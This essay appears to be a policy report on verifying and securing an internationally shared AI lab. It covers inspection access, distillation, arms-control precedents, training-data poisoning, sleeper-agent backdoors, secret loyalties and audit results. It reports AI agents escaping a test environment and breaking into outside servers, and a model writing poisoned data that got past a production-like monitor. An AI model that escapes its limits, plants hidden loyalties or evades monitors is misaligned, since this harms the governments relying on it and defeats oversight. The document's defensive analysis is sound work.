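| Access | What a member could verify | What it could carry away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | Whether the lab's statements fit together and match other evidence | News of what the model can do, which tells a rival what is possible |
| Queries | How the model behaves on the member's own tests | Answers it could use for distillation |
| Logs and training records | Which code and data went into the model, and how the lab used its chips | Most of the methods |
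| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while working on an input | Whether the model seems to know or intend something that its answers hide | Material for a better copy, and eventually the weights |
| Full weights | All of the model's behaviour, including what it can do after retraining | The model |

Small details can change how much each level of access reveals. Some companies have let users see the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word, as well as the word it chooses. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used such probabilities to recover the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services. A joint lab could give testers the text of each answer and withhold the probabilities.

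A member who can record activations throughout a model could work out most of its weights, because much of the model's computation is multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. Suppose a tiny layer computes *ax* + *by*, where *a* and *b* are secret weights. If inputs of 1 and 2 produce 13, and inputs of 2 and 1 produce 11, then *a* must be 3 and *b* must be 5. A layer with 10,000 inputs needs about 10,000 such examples, which a member could collect from one long document. The lab should therefore run members' analysis on its own machines and release only the conclusions.

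### Distillation, the leak that remains

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a state copy much of what a model does without taking the weights. Limits on outgoing data do little to stop it, because a billion tokens of answers take up only about four gigabytes. At a lab that sends out 10,000 tokens a second, a thief restricted to 1% of the traffic would need 79 years to send out the weights of a trillion-parameter model, but only about four months to collect a billion tokens.

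On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The firms allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide where a request comes from. According to the agencies, Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

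The agencies say DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January of that year. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch. The general accusation has more support, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported large distillation campaigns by Chinese firms earlier in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both companies compete with the firms they accuse.

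China's foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, but that does not settle whether these firms broke their terms of access.

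The agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the model's answers to users they suspect of distilling it. These defences suit a company that can ban a customer. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that AI companies have to weigh preventing misuse against giving people easy access. A joint lab would find this harder, because the suspected customer might also be an owner with a genuine account and a right to use it. Altering the answers would be worse still, because a member honestly testing the model's safety would get false results.

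A quota on test questions would help by limiting how much output each member can collect. If each member could ask 10,000 questions a year and each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, a member would collect 20 million tokens a year. But even a small sample can be valuable if it contains the model's full reasoning. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model, and the open model then beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. It already knew most of the mathematics, so the result does not mean that 1,000 answers can transfer all of a model's abilities.

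The lab can keep members from using test answers for distillation by storing those answers on its own machines and releasing only scores. It cannot withhold answers in everyday use, because members will want to read what they paid for. Any lab that serves its members will therefore leak some of the model's abilities to them. Its treaty should set penalties for distillation instead of assuming that technology will prevent it.

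### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar problem, because a plant that could make nerve agent may also contain commercial or military secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it can limit what the inspectors see by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

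The inspected state can restrict chemical analysis too. Inspectors can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode, which shows whether a sample contains a chemical on the agreed lists and hides everything else. If the state keeps inspectors out of a room to protect a secret, it still has to make every reasonable effort to answer their concern another way.

Nobody knows how well these rules would work in a serious dispute, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The inspected state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Removing traces of a chemical from a plant in that time may be hard, but deleting a file takes seconds, so a joint lab would need records that its host could not alter before the inspectors entered.

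### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear states may one day need to prove that an object they are dismantling is a real warhead. An inspector who measured its radiation in detail could learn how to build one. In 2007 Britain and Norway began working on an information barrier, a sealed device that measures an object and displays only a pass or a fail. Their prototype recorded a container's full radiation pattern to check for weapons-grade plutonium, but showed the inspector only a green or red light.

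The host fears that such a box secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical boxes from a joint design. The inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and takes others away to examine. The host keeps the box that has been near the warhead.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the secret measurement never exists in readable form. Suppose a real warhead would add 300 counts to a particular detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, and preloads every other detector so that a real warhead would bring it to 1,000 too. With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees 1,000 on every detector and learns nothing about the design. A fake that added only 260 counts would leave the first detector at 960.

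The host could cheat by loading the detectors with false numbers that match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the object being inspected and which to use on a warhead both sides accept as real. A cheating host has at best an even chance of escaping each round, so the chance of catching it after five rounds is about 97%. A Princeton team tested the idea in 2016 using metal cubes instead of warheads. The method requires at least one warhead that everyone agrees is genuine.

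An AI lab could compare models much more easily by using cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single weight changes it completely. Members can compare the fingerprint of the model they tested with that of the model in use without seeing either file. Matching fingerprints show that the two models are the same, but not whether the model is dangerous.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

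In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where British specialists could examine the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014 an oversight board chaired by a senior British intelligence official reviewed their work.

The staff could read Huawei's source code, but they struggled to confirm that it was the code running in British networks. In principle, they could build a program from the source code and compare it with the one Huawei shipped, but Huawei's build process was too complicated for them to repeat reliably. The result of a build can depend on the version of each tool, the order of the steps and even the date. In 2018 the oversight board reported that it could offer only "limited assurance" that the risks were under control.

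A year later the board was still worried, mainly about poor engineering. In one product the staff found 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions. British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. The centre showed how badly Huawei managed its software but could not rule out deliberate tampering.

In 2020 American sanctions cut Huawei off from many of the chips it used, and British officials concluded that they could not vouch for products redesigned to use replacements. Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. A joint lab could have the same problem if it retrained its model or changed its chips faster than members could inspect the changes.

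### An inspection at a joint lab

The three precedents suggest an inspection in a closed room at the lab. Members' experts would work on the lab's machines, without phones or recorders, and staff from two other states would check the experts' notes before they left the room. This would apply managed access, as used in chemical inspections, to computers. Twenty pages of notes might come to 40 kilobytes, which is far too little data to distill the model usefully but enough to describe a good training recipe. The experts should therefore have freer access in that room to the model's answers than to its training methods.

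For routine checks, software could replace the experts. Members would agree on a test program, read its source code and each compile it. If their compiled copies had the same fingerprint as the lab's, they would know that the lab was running the code they had read, which the staff in Banbury could not establish. The program would give the model thousands of questions and release a pass or a fail. Confidential computing could show that nobody had replaced the program, though this assurance is limited when the host controls the hardware.

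Every member has to approve the tests, because even a one-bit answer can reveal secret information. A member allowed to write its own test could ask whether the first digit of the learning rate, an important training setting, is above five. A thousand such questions would yield up to 125 bytes, enough for many of the key settings. But the lab must not see the questions in advance, or it could train the model to pass. Members could submit sealed questions of an agreed type for the program to open.

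A model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Inspectors could compare its answers in the inspection room with a random sample of its ordinary work, though other members' questions in that sample would need protection.

Checking how the lab made the model is harder. The lab could save the weights at regular intervals during training and send every member a fingerprint of each saved version, along with fingerprints of the code and data. The lab could not alter these files later without changing their fingerprints. Inspectors could then pick one interval, repeat the training on the declared data from the weights saved at its start, and see whether they reached the next saved version.

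If a training run has 1,000 intervals and inspectors repeat 100 of them at random, the computing bill rises by about a tenth. If someone secretly changed the training in 50 intervals, the inspectors would almost certainly find at least one. The chance would be about 65% with ten changed intervals and 10% with only one. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch sustained cheating than a single well-placed change.

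Repeating a training run also rarely produces exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and thousands of chips do not always finish in the same order. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and someone could try to hide cheating within them. In 2024 Megha Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford got exact matches across different types of chip by recording how the original run had rounded its numbers, but they used small models.

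Members also need to know whether the lab trained something it never declared. They can compare the computing time available with the time they have confirmed. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide:

10,000 × 24 hours × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

If inspectors can account for 7 million of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 equal about 280 chips running all month. That is too few to train a new leading model but plenty to retrain an existing one for a secret purpose.

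### What is ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how close such methods are to being usable. It mainly considers the United States and China checking each other's separate projects, and its estimates date from November 2024.

| Method | Readiness |
| --- | --- |
| Visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Possible immediately, if the host allows it |
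| Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers | Strong precedent in other fields |
| Slowing data between groups of chips so that they can answer questions but not train together | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Confirming that the tested model is the one in use | Simple versions soon, but current chips may not resist a major state |
| Adding a tamper-resistant processor that monitors each AI chip | One version could take under two years to design and test |
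| Repeating parts of a training run in a data centre that every side trusts | Needs years of research and development |
| Using an AI system that all sides trust to inspect the model and report only the result | Depends on future progress in AI |

The trusted data centre may be the hardest item, because the inspectors' machines would briefly hold the code, the data and the weights. Members of a joint lab could design and guard such a building together from the start, whereas two rival projects would have to negotiate access after each had built its own.

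One advantage of an AI inspector is that it could read everything, report whether the model passed and then be deleted, whereas a human inspector would remember what they read. But members would have to agree on who trained the AI inspector, and they would have the same questions about it that they could not answer about the first model.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent approaches to verification, three based on technology and three on people, but warned that much of the technology had not been built or tested under attack. A joint lab would have to rely heavily on people for the next few years.

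### Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators can do some of this work, but employees have to know what they may tell the evaluators. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published its findings in late August, and about a month later OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

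OpenAI says an investigation found that all three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also claims to have found a pattern of violations but has not given details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

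The researchers gave separate accounts of what happened:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni said that the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and their joint letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

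In that letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They argued that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, staff would have to guess what was allowed. OpenAI denies using pretexts and says it has not abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Without the evidence from the investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke the rules or whether OpenAI applied them fairly.

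A joint lab should expect disputes over what staff tell inspectors, with the added suspicion that an employee is helping their own government. It could give staff a written list of what they may disclose, and name someone who can decide unclear cases within a day. Before the lab dismisses an employee over contact with an inspector, a panel drawn from several members should see the evidence. Otherwise, the host could use secrecy rules to silence the people who know most about the model.

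Some companies are giving evaluators more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

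An evaluator with access to a lab's secrets becomes a target too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts on public models, and that in May attackers searched its systems for weaknesses but failed to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. If a joint lab shared secrets with such a group, the evaluator's office might be easier for a spy to enter than the lab. The evaluators should therefore work on the lab's machines and leave their files there.

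## Covert tampering with a jointly trained model

Inspectors can confirm that the host is running the model the members tested and still miss something that one member hid in it during training. For some states, tampering with the model could be worth more than stealing it. A stolen copy becomes less useful when the lab trains a better model, and the other members still have a sound original. But if one member secretly alters the shared model, all the others come to rely on a system that serves that member's interests.

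The clearest example is a model that writes code for seven governments and adds subtle flaws that only one of their intelligence services knows how to find. That service would gain a way into the other six governments' networks. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a scenario in which Chinese intelligence does this to an American coding model. The developer takes nine months to notice, and by then nobody can tell which of the code written in the meantime is safe.

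Tampering could also affect later models. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) warns that once AI does nearly all of the research behind new models, a model with a hidden allegiance could pass it on to its successors.

Tampering is harder than theft. The attacker can't be sure the change will survive later training, and a member that gets caught may lose a model it helped to pay for. No state is publicly known to have done this to a leading AI model. Banerjee and Aarne still consider states the most likely attackers, because states have the motive and the money and have sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial plants before. The real case they cite is much smaller: a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text online that DeepSeek used in training its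 R1 model, and this let users get past the model's safeguards.

### Hidden behaviour and open disagreement

A backdoor depends on a trigger, such as a phrase or the name of a ministry. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one party, and it may not need a trigger. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats the difference as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a loyal model takes one fixed action in narrow circumstances, much like a simple backdoor. At the other, it looks for chances to help its beneficiary in every conversation and chooses its own methods. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable of this broader form of loyalty but might soon be.

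Members of a joint lab will also disagree openly about how the model should behave. One may want it to describe a disputed island as national territory, and another may want it to refuse certain questions about religion. If they settle this by vote and publish the rule, the losing side may resent the result, but nobody has deceived it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly distinguishes loyalties that a developer has written down, which governance and public scrutiny may be able to deal with, from secret ones, which are designed to escape both.

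Undeclared bias is harder to classify. A member that supplies most of the data in its own language may tilt the model towards its view of history without meaning to. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about this kind of bias, because evaluators can find it by asking political questions repeatedly. However, people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Intent is also difficult to establish. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. The company called this unintended. Investigators can prove that a member failed to declare data or changes to the training code, so a lab would do better to punish that failure than to argue about intent.

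### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Its clients included more than 120 countries, among them Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to the Daily Herald's reprint of a Washington Post investigation. Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, all NATO members, also used its machines. The customers did not know that American and West German intelligence owned the company and had rigged the machines so that they could easily read the messages.

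The company had first made a deal with the CIA in 1951, according to Gizmodo. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970 and began running the company together. The Germans left in the early 1990s because they feared exposure. The CIA bought their share and continued to own and run the company until 2018.

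Customers' checks failed partly because the machines did encrypt their messages. A cipher machine of this kind mixes each message with a stream of characters that should look random. The rigged machines produced streams that passed the usual statistical tests but contained patterns that American codebreakers could exploit. A customer needed very good codebreakers of its own to notice these patterns. The Soviet Union and China, which had them, distrusted the company and never became customers.

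Customers who grew suspicious often had to rely on Crypto AG's own explanations. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. The company sent a mathematician who was secretly working with the CIA to Buenos Aires. He blamed an older device, and Argentina kept buying. Most of the staff apparently did not know who owned the company, so they could vouch for its products sincerely. One engineer who fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines lost his job in 1977.

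Rumours of the rigging got out. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, and the press reported the rigging later that decade. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) says the rigging had long been known and only the classified documents describing it were new. Yet suspicion without proof did not drive away enough customers to end the operation, and the company kept selling machines well into the 21st century.

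Members of a joint lab would start with more access than these customers, who bought a finished machine and had no say in its design. But a model is harder to inspect than a cipher, which follows rules that a good mathematician can study, because nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from a trillion weights. Switzerland's neutrality reassured customers but did not protect them, so putting a lab in a neutral country would not be enough to protect its members.

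### How little planted data it takes

A member could tamper with a model without editing the weights directly, by adding poisoned documents to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and tried to plant a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

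A lab therefore can't rely on a huge dataset to make a small amount of poisoned data harmless. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant a sophisticated loyalty in a model, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and even the largest model tested was small compared with today's leading models. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

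Staff could look for planted documents by reading a sample. If they read a random 1% of the dataset, each planted document has a 99% chance of escaping them. The chance that they come across at least one of 250 is:

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Reading a 1% sample helps only if readers recognise the planted documents in it. If they recognised one in ten of those they saw, the chance of catching any would fall to about 22%. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. One person reading a document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 22 years to read 1% of them. Leading models train on far more text, so AI systems have to do most of the reading.

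AI monitors can miss planted data too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would act against its developers' intentions. The data also had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against that monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. Such a monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, but the result is a good reason for a lab not to let data suppliers test their data against its monitor first, although the suppliers would then have to trust whoever ran the monitor.

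A result from November is more worrying for a lab that combines data from several states. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, planted a backdoor that made a model answer in German when a particular name appeared. None of the 5,000 planted examples contained German, and a model trained on them alone never showed this behavior. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never without it. They found similar effects in other settings, including one in which the planted data made the model misaligned.

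One member's data could therefore pass a test on its own and become dangerous only when the lab mixed it with another member's honest data. Clarke and colleagues used small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the planted ones. But members contributing to the same task would probably supply similar examples, so the lab should test the mixture it plans to use.

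### How often audits find a hidden aim

The lab can also examine the finished model. Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived safety training, and training the models on prompts meant to provoke it could teach them to hide it better.

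Two studies from 2026 measured how often auditors find such behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours. Some of these models subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when users already held extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it.

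| Study | What the auditors had | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation and the most useful extra tool | 58% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Various tools, on the models that were hardest to audit | 22.2% on average |
| Lamerton and Roger | Five standard questioning techniques, without knowing whom the model served | 0% |
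| Lamerton and Roger | The same techniques, knowing whom it served | 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model |

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the first counts whole investigations with ten guesses each and the second counts single attempts. They probably understate what a well-funded audit could do today, because Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as their auditor. But a state could hide a loyalty more carefully than these researchers did, which would lower the rates.

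Forethought suggested in January that audits based on questioning could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. That now looks too optimistic for loyalties as narrow as the ones Lamerton and Roger tested. They recommend trying methods that look inside the model, since earlier researchers had detected sleeper agents from models' internal activations. Such methods need one of the deeper levels of inspection, which also reveal more about the weights. In *AuditBench*, methods that look inside the model did worse overall than the best tools that only prompted it.

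A joint lab has one advantage over these auditors: a short list of suspects. It could test the model for loyalty to each member in turn and compare the results with those for similar states outside the project. It needs this comparison because even Lamerton and Roger's untampered models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal when auditors pushed hard enough. The lab would still have to guess what triggers the loyalty, and a careful member might have the model favour a friendly company instead of the state itself.

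### Records, signatures and repeated training

Since audits miss so much, the lab also needs to control what goes into the model. Forethought recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, prevent anyone from swapping one model for another, and audit the trained model. In January, Forethought suspected that leading companies were doing only the audits.

**Provenance records.** The lab would record each document's fingerprint, which member supplied it and who approved it. Every member would keep a copy of the list so that nobody could quietly rewrite it. Each fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so the fingerprints for 260 million documents would need about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Banerjee and Aarne also propose that developers sign each saved version of the weights, which makes a swapped model easier to detect. They suspect that developers vet the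 private data used late in training less strictly than public web text, although insiders can reach it more easily, so a joint lab should record that data first. A provenance record cannot show that a document is harmless, but it helps investigators find the source of a bad one and may deter a member that expects an investigation.

**Sign-off by several states.** Staff from more than one state would have to approve any change to the data or the training code. Two states might not be enough, since they could collude, as the CIA and the BND did when they rigged Crypto AG's machines. At least one approver should come from a state that distrusts the one proposing the change. Approvers will still miss some sabotage. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* describes a test in which reviewers looked for sabotage in 11 sets of AI research code. The best AI reviewer scored 0.77,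 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and people working with AI help did slightly worse.

If inspectors repeat part of the training and get the same result, they know that the declared code and data produced it. If that code or data was poisoned, the repeat also reproduces the backdoor. The check is still useful because it forces an attacker to put the poison in the declared data or code, where other members can look for it and trace it.

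**Independent audits.** Members should bring their own audit tools, because someone who can tamper with the model may also be able to tamper with the lab's tests. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. The paper advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the model. Sealed questions would also help, because a tamperer could not practise against them.

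**A second training run.** The lab could have a separate team, drawn from other states, train a second model without one member's data or code, then compare the two models. This might expose a hidden behaviour that audits had missed, but it would nearly double the cost of training. Even without tampering, two runs produce slightly different models, so a difference would justify an investigation but would not prove tampering. There appears to be no published test of this defence at a leading lab.

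A cheaper version would use small trial models, each leaving out a different member's data. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that small models pick up simple backdoors about as easily as large models do. But the trials could lead the lab to blame the wrong member. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, removing the clean data made the backdoor disappear, so leaving out an honest member's data might have the same effect. Small models would also be poor at revealing a loyalty that only a very capable model could act on. A full second run would make most sense for a model that members' armed forces or intelligence services would depend on.

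### Why secrecy makes tampering easier

Compartmentalisation weakens most of these defences. Restricting a data recipe to four people limits who can leak it, but if one of them changes it, only the other three can notice. A compartment staffed by a single state would be worse, because that state could approve its own changes.

Arrangements that protect members' trade secrets can also hide tampering. For example, a member that kept its grader's code secret could design the grader to give higher marks to answers favouring its government. This could train the model to be loyal to that government, and the other members would see only the scores. Members should therefore have to open their graders to review, even if they can keep other tools closed.

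The conflict is milder for the weights, because members can compare fingerprints of the file without the lab loosening its limits on who may open it. For data and training code, the lab can grant permission to read separately from permission to change. Someone with only read access might leak the data or code but cannot tamper with it. The lab could let very few people make changes and a larger group check them.

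That group might have two people from each member state, who would read all the data and training code on the lab's own machines. Every state would then have at least two people who knew the lab's methods in detail. Members that worry most about outside spies may find this too risky and prefer a smaller group. For members that worry more about one another, the risk is probably worth taking, because their secondees will take home much of the know-how anyway, and a successful backdoor could compromise every government that uses the model.
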